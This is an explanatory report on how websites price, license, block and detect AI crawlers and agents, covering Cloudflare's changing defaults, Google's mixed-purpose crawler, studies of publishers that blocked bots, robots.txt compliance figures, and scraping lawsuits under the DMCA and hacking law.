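Lohe and colleagues argue for many small sales. They consider paying per request more natural for software than paying by the month, because an agent mostly makes cheap purchases while completing a task. Small sales also open the market to small buyers. At $5 per 1,000 articles, a start-up can buy the 10,000 it needs for $50, while a company that sold only annual licences would turn it away. The site can also see from each sale which article the buyer wanted.

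The case against charging per use is that it discourages uses that would do no harm. If an article costs 0.5 cents but would add only 0.3 cents of value to an answer, the AI company leaves it out. The user gets a worse answer and the site earns nothing, although one more copy would have cost the site almost nothing.

A blanket licence avoids this by letting the buyer use everything in a catalogue for a fixed fee. US radio stations, for example, pay ASCAP or BMI, societies that represent songwriters and music publishers, for the right to play any song in their catalogues. The societies divide the money largely according to how often each song is played. The founders of the RSL licence format also started the RSL Collective, a non-profit meant to do the same for websites.

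Selling a whole catalogue can raise more money than selling its parts separately. Suppose a technology site and a cookery site offer annual licences to two AI companies. One values the technology articles at $8,000 and the recipes at $2,000, while the other values the technology articles at $2,000 and the recipes at $8,000.

| What the sites sell | Best price | Licences sold | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|
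| Separate licences | $8,000 each | 2 | $16,000 |
| One licence for both sites | $10,000 | 2 | $20,000 |

The joint licence earns the sites $4,000 more and lets both companies use everything. The gain depends on the two companies valuing the content differently. If both valued the technology articles at $8,000 and the recipes at $2,000, the sites would earn $20,000 either way.

The two sites then have to divide the money, which again raises the problem of counting uses. Pachal reports that AirOps, a marketing software company, studied more than 548,000 pages and found that only about 15 percent of what ChatGPT retrieves reaches its final answers. A society that paid by citation would give nothing for the other 85 percent. Pachal argues that those pages still have value, because uncited sources can shape an answer and a page that isn't needed for one question may be essential for the next.

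Pachal also distinguishes between companies whose applications answer users' questions, which want to pay only for what they use, and companies that build search indexes, which want as many pages as possible. A blanket licence suits the index builders better, and small sales suit the application companies. A site could reasonably offer both if it bars index builders from reselling the text to application companies that would otherwise have paid the site.

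### What competition law allows

In *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. CBS* (1979), the US Supreme Court declined to treat the music societies' blanket licence as automatically illegal, although a society that sets one price for thousands of competing sellers looks much like a cartel. The court reasoned partly that the licence was a different product from any one song and that no songwriter could offer it alone. ASCAP and BMI still operate under court settlements dating from 1941. They must license anyone who asks, a judge sets the fee if the two sides can't agree, and songwriters can still sell their work directly.

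Publishers could copy that structure, but it would give them less bargaining power than it gives songwriters. A radio station that wants a particular song can't substitute another, while an AI company can often get the same news from a different publisher. The station also clearly needs permission to broadcast the song, whereas the courts have yet to settle when an AI company needs permission to use an article. To raise the price of widely reported news, publishers would have to jointly refuse to sell it, which is also what competition authorities are most likely to challenge.

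Sites could face more legal risk if they let a marketplace set their prices than if each site sets its own. TollBit says it can detect surges in demand across all its publishers and adjust prices to match. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords using data they had pooled. The two cases differ because TollBit's demand data come from visits to sites, not from rivals' private price plans, but publishers should still get legal advice before they let shared software set their prices.

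Governments can also permit joint bargaining by law. Canada's Online News Act of 2023 exempted news publishers from parts of competition law so that they could bargain as a group with the largest platforms over links to their stories. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, which a single collective distributes. Meta paid nothing and instead removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada.

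## Deciding which bots to refuse

A site that charges for access has to turn away bots whose operators don't pay, because otherwise no operator has a reason to pay. How much the site loses by refusing a bot depends on what the operator would use the page for. A site loses little at first by refusing a training crawler, but it could lose most of its search visitors by refusing Googlebot.

### What a site loses with each kind of bot

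Refusing a training crawler has no effect on whether a site appears in AI answers today, according to *Choosing how AI tools may use your content*, a help page from the website builder Springnest, but later models may know less about the site. A newspaper may not mind, but Lee's *Say it once* gives the example of a shop that wants chatbots to suggest its products when someone asks for the best sofa for a small apartment. Such a shop might want AI companies to train on everything it publishes.

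A site can also block bots it didn't mean to refuse. Chowdhury cites an audit by Longpre and colleagues, who looked at text from the most actively maintained sites in three training datasets. They found that robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers grew from covering almost none of that text in April 2023 to more than a quarter of it in April 2024. They warned that publishers reacting to commercial crawlers were also blocking archives and researchers.

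How much traffic a site risks by refusing a search crawler depends on whose crawler it is. Suppose a site gets 100,000 visits a month through links from search engines and AI services. If Google supplies 88 percent of them, as Weiss and colleagues estimate for the web as a whole, refusing Googlebot puts 88,000 visits at risk. ChatGPT's recorded share peaked at 0.90 percent, or 900 visits. Even if the true number were three times as high, refusing OpenAI's search crawler would put only 2,700 visits at risk, worth $54 at two cents each. The site's owner might still hesitate, because the site would also disappear from a service that more people may use next year.

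Refusing an agent removes a page from live answers. *Cloudflare just changed the AI crawler defaults*, a consultant's note, points out that a site that blocks agents on pages with advertising removes the pages that earn it money from these answers. A hotel could lose a booking if an assistant can't read its room prices. The effect on a newspaper is harder to predict because the person asking might visit the newspaper instead, but the agent can usually find the same news elsewhere.

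There is little evidence on how often each of these happens. Watanabe and Nakayashiki note that earlier studies of crawler access measured whether bots fetch pages or have permission to, but not what those fetches lead to.

### Googlebot and other mixed-purpose crawlers

Googlebot collects pages for both ordinary search and AI, so a site that blocks it to keep its articles out of AI answers also disappears from Google's search results. Charging Googlebot has the same effect if Google doesn't pay. Cloudflare argues that publishers therefore have to accept Google's use of their pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode.

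Disallowing Google-Extended doesn't keep a site's pages out of AI Overviews, because Google-Extended covers training and Google treats AI Overviews as part of search. In 2025 Cloudflare introduced a content signal that sites can use to refuse the use of their pages in AI answers, but Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare offers way to block AI Overviews* reported that it was unclear whether Google would comply.

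Weiss and colleagues estimate that Google has access to about twice as much information as leading AI companies, and attribute this to its mixed-purpose crawler. Some of the difference is probably due to Google running the largest search engine, because it would crawl more pages than its rivals even if sites could refuse its AI use without refusing search.

Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells bot controls and takes a share of what crawlers pay, so it would have more to sell if Google had a separate AI crawler that sites could block or charge. Nearly 80 percent of leading AI companies are Cloudflare customers, by its own count, and many of them compete with Google. But the dilemma doesn't depend on Cloudflare's figures, since any site owner can check how many of their own visitors come from Google.

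### How Cloudflare changed its defaults

Many site owners keep the default settings, so Cloudflare's defaults affect how much of the web AI companies can read without asking. In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites. It also gave owners the option to block AI bots only on pages with ads. Neither setting applied to mixed-purpose crawlers, because blocking them could have removed sites from search results.

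A year later, Lee and Becker announced two changes for 15 September 2026. By default, new sites would admit search bots but block training bots and agents on pages with advertising, which Lee and Becker took as a sign that the owner expects a person to see the page. Cloudflare would also treat a mixed-purpose crawler according to the strictest rule that applied to any of its purposes, so any site that blocked training would also block Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot. The Next Web's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline* (2026) reported that the defaults would also cover free customers who had never changed their settings.

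The second change was much riskier for site owners. A newspaper that had blocked training in 2025 to keep GPTBot out could have disappeared from Google in September without touching its settings. Only owners who noticed the change could opt out beforehand. Cloudflare wanted the threat to make companies split their crawlers, and Weiss and colleagues hoped to end mixed-purpose crawling within a year.

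Cloudflare softened the plan before it took effect. On 21 August, Lee announced that a company could keep using one crawler for search and training, and still enter sites that refuse training, if it met four conditions:

- it obeys a no-training preference in robots.txt;
- it lets sites opt out of AI summaries;
- it shows owners which of their pages were available for training, along with figures on how their content performed in search;
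- it can show publicly that refusing training doesn't hurt a site's ordinary search results.

Lee also replaced the planned defaults. If an owner tells Cloudflare during sign-up that a site earns money from advertising, the site now starts with training disallowed. Other new sites start with no blocks. The post mentions no default block on agents.

On 15 September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced that it had agreed a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, describes the four settings for training that a site can now choose from:

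| Setting | Training-only bots, such as GPTBot | Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Cloudflare admits them | Cloudflare admits them |
| Disallow AI Training | Cloudflare blocks them | Cloudflare admits them for search and publishes a no-training preference |
| Block on pages with ads | Cloudflare blocks them on those pages | Cloudflare blocks them on those pages |
| Block | Cloudflare blocks them everywhere | Cloudflare blocks them everywhere, including for search |

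"Block" is now a much stronger choice than it was in August. About 17 percent of Cloudflare's sites were blocking training, and fewer than 1 percent were blocking search. Cloudflare changed the training blocks to the new "Disallow" setting, so those sites stayed in Google's results. An owner who now switches from "Disallow" to "Block" for better protection will also shut out Googlebot.

With "Disallow", Cloudflare can write the site's preferences into robots.txt. For news.example, the new lines might look like this:

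```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

Cloudflare also blocks GPTBot and ClaudeBot on its network, so they can't get the article by ignoring robots.txt. It can't block Google-Extended this way, because Googlebot makes the request and the site's owner wants to admit Googlebot for search. Rijo points out that the owner then depends on Google to respect the preference in robots.txt after collecting the page.

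The three companies kept their mixed-purpose crawlers, which Cloudflare has labelled Accountable. But Microsoft doesn't plan to support the new robots.txt rule until early 2027, so Bingbot doesn't seem to meet Lee's first condition for that label yet. Until Microsoft adds support, a site that chooses "Disallow" lets Bingbot in but can't effectively use robots.txt to refuse training.

Cloudflare may find it difficult to withdraw an Accountable label from Google, because it would then have to block Googlebot on sites that refuse training, an outcome it has just avoided. It plans more checks, and its *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) introduced a system in October to test whether recognised bots keep obeying robots.txt and slow down when a site returns a 429 (too many requests). These tests can't show what a company does with a page after fetching it.

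Site owners should check that Googlebot can still read their pages after any change to these settings. In *Report That Cloudflare AI Bot Blocking Prevents Googlebot From Indexing Sites*, Montti (August 2026) relayed an anecdotal claim that blocking training bots had already kept Googlebot out. Cloudflare says the block didn't apply to mixed-purpose crawlers then, so another rule may have been responsible.

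The episode also shows how much influence Cloudflare has. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's troubling shift from guardian to gatekeeper* objected to the 2025 default because it made the company a central arbiter of what information flows on the internet. The 2026 compromise also raises a competition concern because Google can keep entering sites that block its rivals' training crawlers. If those rivals pay for access, they will be buying pages that Google gets for free, even if Google uses them only for search and answers.

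### What regulators have required of Google

In June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to separate some of these uses without splitting its crawler. Google must let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews without leaving ordinary search or losing their ranking. CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026), a Chinese report on the order, says the opt-out must also cover AI Mode and Discover.

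Google must also link clearly to publishers whose content it uses in AI results, and let them stop it from using their data for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). It has nine months, until early March 2027, to make the changes, though the CMA expects some sooner. Afterwards, Google must file regular compliance reports.

Google was already testing an opt-out with a limited number of UK sites and said it would gradually extend it worldwide. Publishers in the test can use the opt-out instead of blocking Googlebot, but those elsewhere can't count on having it yet.

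If Google had a separate crawler for AI answers, a site could refuse or charge it and see the result in its own logs. With an opt-out, Googlebot still collects the page and Google decides internally where to use it. A site could search for its own articles in AI Overviews to find obvious breaches, but it would have trouble noticing if Google demoted it in ordinary search. A separate CMA requirement that Google rank ordinary results objectively, reported in Computer Weekly's *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search* (2026), may help here.

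The CMA thinks these controls put publishers in a stronger position to negotiate content deals with Google, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives U.K. Publishers A Way To Opt Out Of AI Search* (2026). A publisher in Google's payment pilot could now threaten to withdraw its articles from AI Overviews without giving up its search traffic. This is more credible than a threat to block Googlebot, but Google loses little if it can get the same facts from another site. The order doesn't require Google to pay for anything.

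The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode in 2025. It was concerned that publishers could not stop Google from using their content in these features. It is also examining Google's use of YouTube creators' videos for training. CBINEWS suggests that the new opt-out may help Google answer the Commission's concerns about search.

### What happened to publishers that blocked AI bots

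The best evidence on blocking comes from Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*. They used old copies of robots.txt to find the week in which each publisher first disallowed an AI bot, then compared the change in its visits with the change at publishers that hadn't yet blocked one. If visits fell by 10 percent at the blockers and 3 percent at the others, the estimated effect would be a drop of about 7 percent. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes changes that affect both groups equally, such as a quiet month for news.

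Their main sample had 30 large news sites, including CNN, the *New York Times* and the BBC. Of these, 24 eventually blocked AI bots, mostly in the second half of 2023. The researchers left out everything after Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, because the summaries could have changed traffic for another reason. They repeated the comparison with three sources of traffic data, covering the first six weeks after a block:

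| Traffic data | Estimated change in weekly visits | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb, estimates of all visits | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush, estimates that try to exclude bots | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore, browsing by a panel of US households | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

A fall in total visits could mean only that fewer bots were counted as visitors. The Comscore data are the best check because they record people's browsing, and they show a similar drop. But the panel is small, and the interval around the estimate includes zero. A second method weights the other publishers to build a closer comparison group, which lowers the estimated drop in the Comscore data to about 2 percent.

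Zhao and Berman ran several tests for other causes. Traffic to the blockers hadn't been falling relative to other publishers beforehand, and a recent drop in visits didn't predict a decision to block. They also assigned publishers random blocking dates, 50 times in each of three versions of the test. In two versions, no random draw produced a drop as large as the real one. In the third, which used only the few publishers that never blocked, the results were too noisy to show much.

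They also checked whether the sites had changed anything else at the same time. In 19 of the 24 robots.txt files, the only changes were new rules for AI bots, and the other five had minor additions. This rules out an accidental block on Googlebot, but robots.txt wouldn't show whether a newspaper had also tightened its paywall or redesigned its front page that month.

The quick drop in visits after blocking is hard to explain. Few readers came from AI services before May 2024, so lost links can't account for much of the 7 percent drop. Zhao and Berman think chatbots mentioned the blocking publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them directly. That explanation is more plausible for blocks on bots that fetch pages for live answers. But many of the new rules named bots such as GPTBot, which collects pages for training, and a model already trained on a newspaper's articles would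 still retain what it learned from them six weeks after a block.

Part of the measured effect may also come from readers moving between publishers. If blocking sends 3.5 percent of one newspaper's visits to a similar one that doesn't block, the study would report a difference of about 7 percent, twice the actual loss, because the second newspaper gains what the first loses. Zhao and Berman acknowledge that competitors may take a blocker's referrals, but their estimates don't separate the competitors' gain from the blocker's loss.

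The result also seems to apply mainly to large publishers. Visits fell by an estimated 3 percent or so for sites ranked 51st to 100th by traffic and rose by nearly 2 percent for those ranked 101st to 500th, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. Even in the main sample, the effect was no longer clear after about 20 weeks.

For a newspaper with a million visits a month worth two cents each, a 7 percent drop in visits would cost $1,400 a month. To make that up, the newspaper would have to sell 1.4 million fetches at $0.001 each, about twice as many requests as HardwareLuxx receives from AI crawlers in a month. Across the SimilarWeb interval, the loss would range from about $140 to $2,600 a month. Blocking would also save the newspaper some server costs, but the study doesn't include those savings.

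A site can't apply these figures to any one kind of bot, because the study treats a publisher as blocking from the first week it disallows any AI bot. The study also predates the wider use of AI search. Most earlier research is also limited, according to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), because it either groups all AI crawlers together or focuses on training. A site could get more useful evidence by blocking agents from a random half of its archive for two months and comparing visits to the two halves. This test would miss any effect on readers who visit the home page directly.

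### Why sites stay open when others close

Sites might all earn more from AI companies if they refused unpaid access together, but each has a reason to allow it. Suppose two newspapers cover the same news, and an AI company needs only one of them for its answers. If both allow unpaid access, each gets visitors worth $100 a month from the company's links. If only one allows it, that newspaper gets all the links, worth $200 a month. If both refuse, the company pays each $150 a month.

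| | B stays open | B refuses unpaid bots |
|---|---|---|
| A stays open | A gets $100, B gets $100 | A gets $200, B gets $0 |
| A refuses unpaid bots | A gets $0, B gets $200 | A gets $150, B gets $150 |

Newspaper A earns more by staying open, whatever B does. It gets $100 instead of nothing if B stays open, and $200 instead of $150 if B refuses. B has the same incentives, so both stay open and earn $100 each, though each would earn $150 if both refused. Some publishers may have reached the same conclusion, since Zhao and Berman observed that several removed their blocks in 2024.

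If the AI company would pay each newspaper a higher amount, $250, A does better to refuse when B refuses, because it would get only $200 from links. But A still loses by refusing alone. The newspapers could settle on both refusing or on neither refusing, and before refusing, each would want some assurance that the other will too. Such assurance is harder to arrange among 35 publishers than between two, especially when competition law limits what they can agree to.

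Google's opt-out raises the same problem. At the click rates in Pew's study, 1,000 searches for a story that several newspapers cover would produce 150 clicks on ordinary results if Google showed no summary. With a summary, they would produce 80, plus 10 clicks on the summary's sources. This assumes that the summary caused the whole difference. A newspaper that opts out alone gives up its share of the 10 source clicks and still competes for the same 80 ordinary clicks, because Google can write the summary from the other papers. If every newspaper opted out and the summary disappeared, they would share 150 clicks.

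A default can help because it closes many sites at once without requiring them to agree. Weiss and colleagues say that Cloudflare's controls created scarcity and gave publishers leverage, and they cite more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. But that count starts two years before the first default, so it can't show how many of the deals resulted from blocking.

The current defaults block much less than the July 2026 plan would have. By default, new sites funded by advertising block training but allow search and agents, and other new sites allow all three. A publisher that wants AI companies to pay for live answers has to block agents itself, and risks losing its place in those answers to a competitor that keeps the default.

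## Dealing with bots that hide or will not pay

Some bots will take pages without paying, whatever the site charges. They may identify themselves honestly but ignore robots.txt, or they may pose as ordinary browsers. An AI company can also buy the site's text from someone who has already copied it, without crawling the site itself.

### How often bots disobey robots.txt

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, the university log study that counted false bot names, also tested whether bots obey robots.txt. It made its sites' rules stricter in stages, from a request to slow down to a ban on everything, and bots obeyed less as the rules got stricter. AI search crawlers rarely opened the file. A crawler that hasn't read it can still appear to obey a request to slow down if it already waits long enough between requests. Impostors may also account for some of the disobedience recorded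 under well-known names.

Researchers can avoid the impostor problem by triggering the visits themselves. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) describes a test with two websites, one that banned all bots with a single rule and another that banned AI crawlers by name. In November 2024, the researchers asked AI assistants to open the sites. The crawlers tested included those of ChatGPT and Meta's assistant, and 23 third-party fetchers used by popular ChatGPT apps. Large companies' crawlers mostly obeyed the bans, but most of the third-party fetchers did not. The result for ChatGPT is now out of date because OpenAI has since changed its policy.

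TollBit, the marketplace, has the most data. It compares its publishers' logs with their robots.txt files and counts every request for a disallowed page as a violation, regardless of the bot operator's stated rules.

| Period | What TollBit counted | Share that went against robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | Requests by all AI bots | 3.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Requests by all AI bots | 13.26% |
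| Last quarter of 2025 | Fetches by all AI bots | 30% |
| First half of 2026, European sites | Identified AI page fetchers | About 15% |

TollBit (2025) published the first two figures, Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reported the third, and Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reported the last. These figures don't form a single trend. The 2026 figure covers one region and one kind of bot. WIRED, also citing TollBit, gave just over 13 percent for the last quarter of 2025, so TollBit may calculate the share in more than one way.

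The share of requests that violate robots.txt can also rise without any bot behaving worse. Suppose a bot never reads robots.txt and spreads its requests evenly over ten sites. If one site disallows it, 10 percent of its requests are violations. If two more sites add the same rule, the share is 30 percent. By June 2025, 73 percent of the sites TollBit tracked disallowed GPTBot. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) points out that newer bots benefit from the opposite effect, because a bot that no site has named can't break a rule. Only 9 percent of European sites disallow Claude-User, compared with 26 percent in North America.

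Both recent reports show ChatGPT-User often fetching content that sites had disallowed. In the last quarter of 2025, 42 percent of its fetches were from sites that had disallowed it. In the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and You.com's Youbot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that named it.

### Does robots.txt apply when a person asks?

OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person asked for the page. Perplexity says much the same about Perplexity-User, and Google took this position on Google-Agent in March 2026. Anthropic says all three of its bots obey the file. TollBit's figures therefore measure how often bots disregard a site's requests, including some cases where the operator never promised to follow them.

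The best-known dispute over hidden crawlers began in August 2025, when Cloudflare accused Perplexity of reading sites that had disallowed its crawler. Chowdhury recounts Cloudflare's claim that Perplexity used bots that did not give its name and came from changing networks. Cloudflare had registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all bots in robots.txt, and asked Perplexity questions about the sites. The answers described the pages' contents. Cloudflare estimated the undeclared traffic at three to six million requests a day, removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking it.

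Perplexity replied that its assistant fetched a page only when a user's question needed it, and did not keep the page for training. It argued that this made the assistant a tool of the reader, like a browser, rather than a crawler. It also said that Cloudflare had confused it with BrowserBase, a company that rents out browsers in the cloud, and that Perplexity generated only a small part of BrowserBase's traffic.

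Cloudflare's test is good evidence that Perplexity obtained pages whose owner had closed them to bots. It is much weaker evidence about the millions of daily requests, because it doesn't show who sent them. Even if Perplexity is right that a fetch for a user needn't obey robots.txt, that doesn't explain why the bot should withhold its name, which a site needs in order to offer it a price.

The underlying disagreement is about what a reader may delegate to software. People already read the web through programs that strip out advertisements or read pages aloud, and few would want a site to approve each one. But an assistant that summarises ten articles leaves ten publishers without a visit from the reader, and the company that runs it sells the summaries. A site can charge agents without settling this disagreement, but it has to be able to recognise them.

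### Limits, challenges and logins

A site that can't identify a bot can still make heavy or automated reading harder for all unidentified visitors. Each way of doing this also affects people and the agents they use.

| Response | What it does to bots | Harm to human readers | Harm to honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Slows any that take many pages | People who share an address use up one another's allowance | Long tasks stall |
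| Challenge | Stops many simple ones | Delays everyone and shuts some people out | The agent fails, and its user may not learn why |
| Login | Ties reading to an account | Casual visitors leave, and the rest give up some privacy | The agent needs its user's account |
| Required signature | Stops those that don't sign | Browsers don't sign, so readers need another way in | Small operators and partial signers lose access |

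A limit per IP address is the mildest of these measures, but it can block ordinary readers and miss slow scrapers. Suppose a newspaper allows 60 pages a minute from one address. If 200 students at a university share an address and each opens a page every two minutes, they make 100 requests a minute and some of them get errors. A scraper that reads one page a minute stays under the limit and collects 525,600 pages in a year. For signed bots, the site can instead set a limit per operator, which is fairer to them because nobody else's requests count against an operator's limit.

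Challenges, such as picture puzzles, do the most harm to readers who use assistive software. Marro and colleagues also warn that blocking well-meant tools pushes their developers towards workarounds, which are less reliable than an agreed means of access. Strict defences can therefore add to the concealed traffic they are meant to stop. They propose a file called agent-permissions.json, in which a site lists what agents may do. A site could, for example, let an agent follow links but limit it to ten posts an hour or require a person's approval first. The site could then concentrate its defences on agents that break the rules. Marro and colleagues admit that sites funded by advertising may not want this arrangement, and many of the publishers that want to charge run such sites.

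A login works only if the server withholds the article until it has checked the account. When TollBit ran commercial scraping services against 30 leading publishers' sites, some returned the full text of paywalled articles. The services failed completely in three cases, where the server itself enforced the paywall. A publisher with subscribers can test its own paywall, and fixing any weakness would protect its subscription income as well as its sales to bots. Requiring a login would hurt a free site much more, because it would lose readers who came for one article.

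Chowdhury suggests requiring signatures only on costly paths, such as a newspaper's search function or bulk downloads from its archive. This limits the damage to readers, but it leaves the newest articles, often the most valuable, without that protection.

### Buying the page from someone who never paid

An AI company can avoid all these defences by buying the page from a scraping company. The site's owner sees a visit from the scraper, or from what looks like a reader, and nothing connects that visit to the AI company. None of the scraping services TollBit tested read robots.txt before fetching a page, so they would have missed any preference stated there.

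Resale reduces what a site earns from charging crawlers, even when the reseller pays the site's price. Suppose a reseller buys an article for one cent and sells copies to 100 AI companies for a tenth of a cent each. The reseller collects ten cents and the site gets one cent, but the site would have earned a dollar by selling to all 100 companies directly at its own price. A site that charges per fetch therefore needs a term that forbids resale or charges for each additional buyer.

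Scrapers can also take a site's text from the results of a search engine that the site wants to admit. In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and three data companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy (Reddit, 2025). It alleges that the three took almost three billion pages of Google results containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), Perplexity allegedly used SerpApi's tool to extract snippets of Reddit posts from Google's results and feed them into the database behind its answers. Reddit also says it planted a test post that only Google's search engine could read, and that Perplexity's answers soon contained it.

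When a scraper copies Reddit posts from Google's search results and sells them, it sends no request to Reddit's servers, so Reddit cannot charge it with a 402 response. A site could prevent this by leaving Google or by telling Google not to show snippets, but it would lose visitors either way. If it does neither, it relies on Google to keep scrapers away from the copied text.

Cloudflare has proposed that services fetching pages on an AI company's behalf add a line to each request naming their client and the intended use, such as `for="openai";use="reference"`. A site could then charge the price it set for OpenAI, whichever company sent the bot. This relies on the service to fill in the line truthfully, and it doesn't help when the service sells a copy it stored earlier.

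### Paying for an answer and training on the page

A bot can also identify itself truthfully, pay the price and then use the page for a purpose the payment didn't cover. Suppose a newspaper sells fetches for live answers at half a cent each and a licence to train on its 100,000 archived articles for $50,000. An AI company could send its answer bot to fetch the whole archive for $500, with a valid signature and payment for every article, and then train on it.

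The pattern of purchases would be the newspaper's best warning that a buyer paying the answer price is collecting training data. Such a buyer wants each article once, while a bot that answers questions comes back to popular articles and never opens most of the archive. The newspaper could cap how many different articles one buyer gets at the answer price. With a cap of 5,000 a month, copying the archive would take 20 months.

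A site can test for some kinds of reuse. In 2025, TollBit built pages showing a code that changed every second, then asked chatbots for the code hundreds of times. ChatGPT gave the same code for about 30 minutes, even to different users, so it was answering from a stored copy. Gemini kept a copy for each user for about 15 minutes. Claude was still giving its first code when the test ended after 16 days. This behaviour may have changed since, but a publisher that sells single-use licences could repeat the test on its own pages.

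Training is harder to detect because a model can learn from an article without repeating it. If the model does repeat a planted phrase, the site can tell that the buyer used the article for training. Otherwise, the site has to rely on a contract, which can forbid training and resale, let an independent auditor inspect the buyer's records, and set a fixed sum for a breach. In a dispute, signed receipts can help prove which articles the buyer took and under what terms.

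A CDN can punish misconduct more widely than a single site can. Cloudflare calls the loss of trusted status on its network "a deterrent with teeth", but the deterrent seems to have limits. PerplexityBot's share of AI-bot requests on the network rose fourteenfold between June and October 2026 despite the penalty. Those requests include refused ones, so the bot did not necessarily get fourteen times as many pages.

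### Is a payment wall a lock?

At a tenth of a cent per page, a single unpaid fetch is not worth a lawsuit. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, could make suing worthwhile. Section 1201 bans getting around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and bans selling tools for doing so. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act, so 1,000 proven acts would be worth at least $200,000, whatever the site charged per page.

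Under section 1201, a measure controls access only if visitors normally have to supply information or go through a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. robots.txt does not meet this test. Ziff Davis, which publishes PCMag and CNET, argued that OpenAI had broken section 1201 by ignoring the file, but Judge Sidney Stein rejected that claim in December 2025. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) calls this the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation. The judge allowed other claims to proceed, including one that OpenAI's answers infringe copyright.

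Two later rulings concern SearchGuard, the system Google uses to check whether a search comes from a person or a program. Google had sued SerpApi for bypassing it. A California judge dismissed the suit in July 2026 but allowed Google to file again. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, quotes the judge's two main reasons. Some results pages contain nothing under copyright, so on those pages SearchGuard doesn't protect a copyrighted work. Where pages contain other people's copyrighted work, Google had not shown that the owners authorized it to use SearchGuard.

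Less than two weeks later, a New York judge, Paul Engelmayer, let Reddit's main claims over the same system go ahead. He found that SearchGuard does control access to works, according to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026). Reddit had argued that a system can qualify as an access control if it lets people in and keeps bulk automated access out, according to the law blog Internet Cases. Shopifreaks' *Reddit’s DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026) reports that Engelmayer treated the cases differently because Reddit's licence to Google names specific prohibited uses, while Google had said only that it held licences in general.

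The ruling also matters to anyone who buys from a scraper. Perplexity had argued that it couldn't be liable for "merely buying scraped data", as Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) put it. Engelmayer found it plausible that SerpApi sold a tool for defeating Google's controls and that Perplexity paid to use it. He dismissed a claim about technology that enables copying, along with Reddit's claims under state law. The surviving claims are still in court, and Reddit still has to prove its allegations, which a judge assumes are true at this stage.

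None of these rulings is about a 402 response. A server that withholds an article until it receives payment is more plausibly a lock than robots.txt is, because the visitor can't read the article without supplying something. A newspaper would also avoid Google's problem over authority for the articles it owns, though not for agency stories it prints under licence. Its case would be much weaker if it sent the 402 only to bots that identify themselves and served the article to any visitor identifying itself as Chrome, because a bot that hid its name would be requesting a page that the server gives to everyone.

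Masnick thinks courts should reject all such claims about pages that anyone can read. Congress wrote section 1201 to protect the digital locks on films and music, and companies have since used it against makers of printer cartridges and garage-door openers. In his view, applying it to web scraping would let large sites charge for access to the open web and shut out everyone else along with the AI companies. He adds that Reddit's users, not Reddit, own the copyright in their posts. This last objection applies less to a newspaper that sells its own reporting.

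### When the agent has a reader's password

A subscriber's agent can read paid articles without bypassing the paywall, because the subscriber has given it the login. The question is whether the subscriber's permission is enough or the site must also agree.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a Perplexity browser with an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon says the agent must identify itself and stay out if Amazon refuses it. Perplexity says an agent has the same rights as the customer who sent it. In March 2026 a district judge in California sided with Amazon at a preliminary stage, reasoning that Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. Perplexity appealed.

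In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above that judge, held that under the federal hacking law it is a person, not an agent, who accesses a computer, as Masnick (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit*. He says the difficult part is working out which person. A newspaper has a defendant worth suing if the company behind the agent counts as that person, but if the subscriber does, it would have to accuse its own customer, which few newspapers would want to do.

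Older decisions of the same court give more protection to pages behind a login than to pages open to the public. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), it held that a company violated hacking law by continuing to use Facebook accounts, with the account holders' permission, after Facebook had told it to stop. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), it found that collecting public pages probably didn't violate that law. A publisher whose articles are free to read can therefore expect little help from hacking law.

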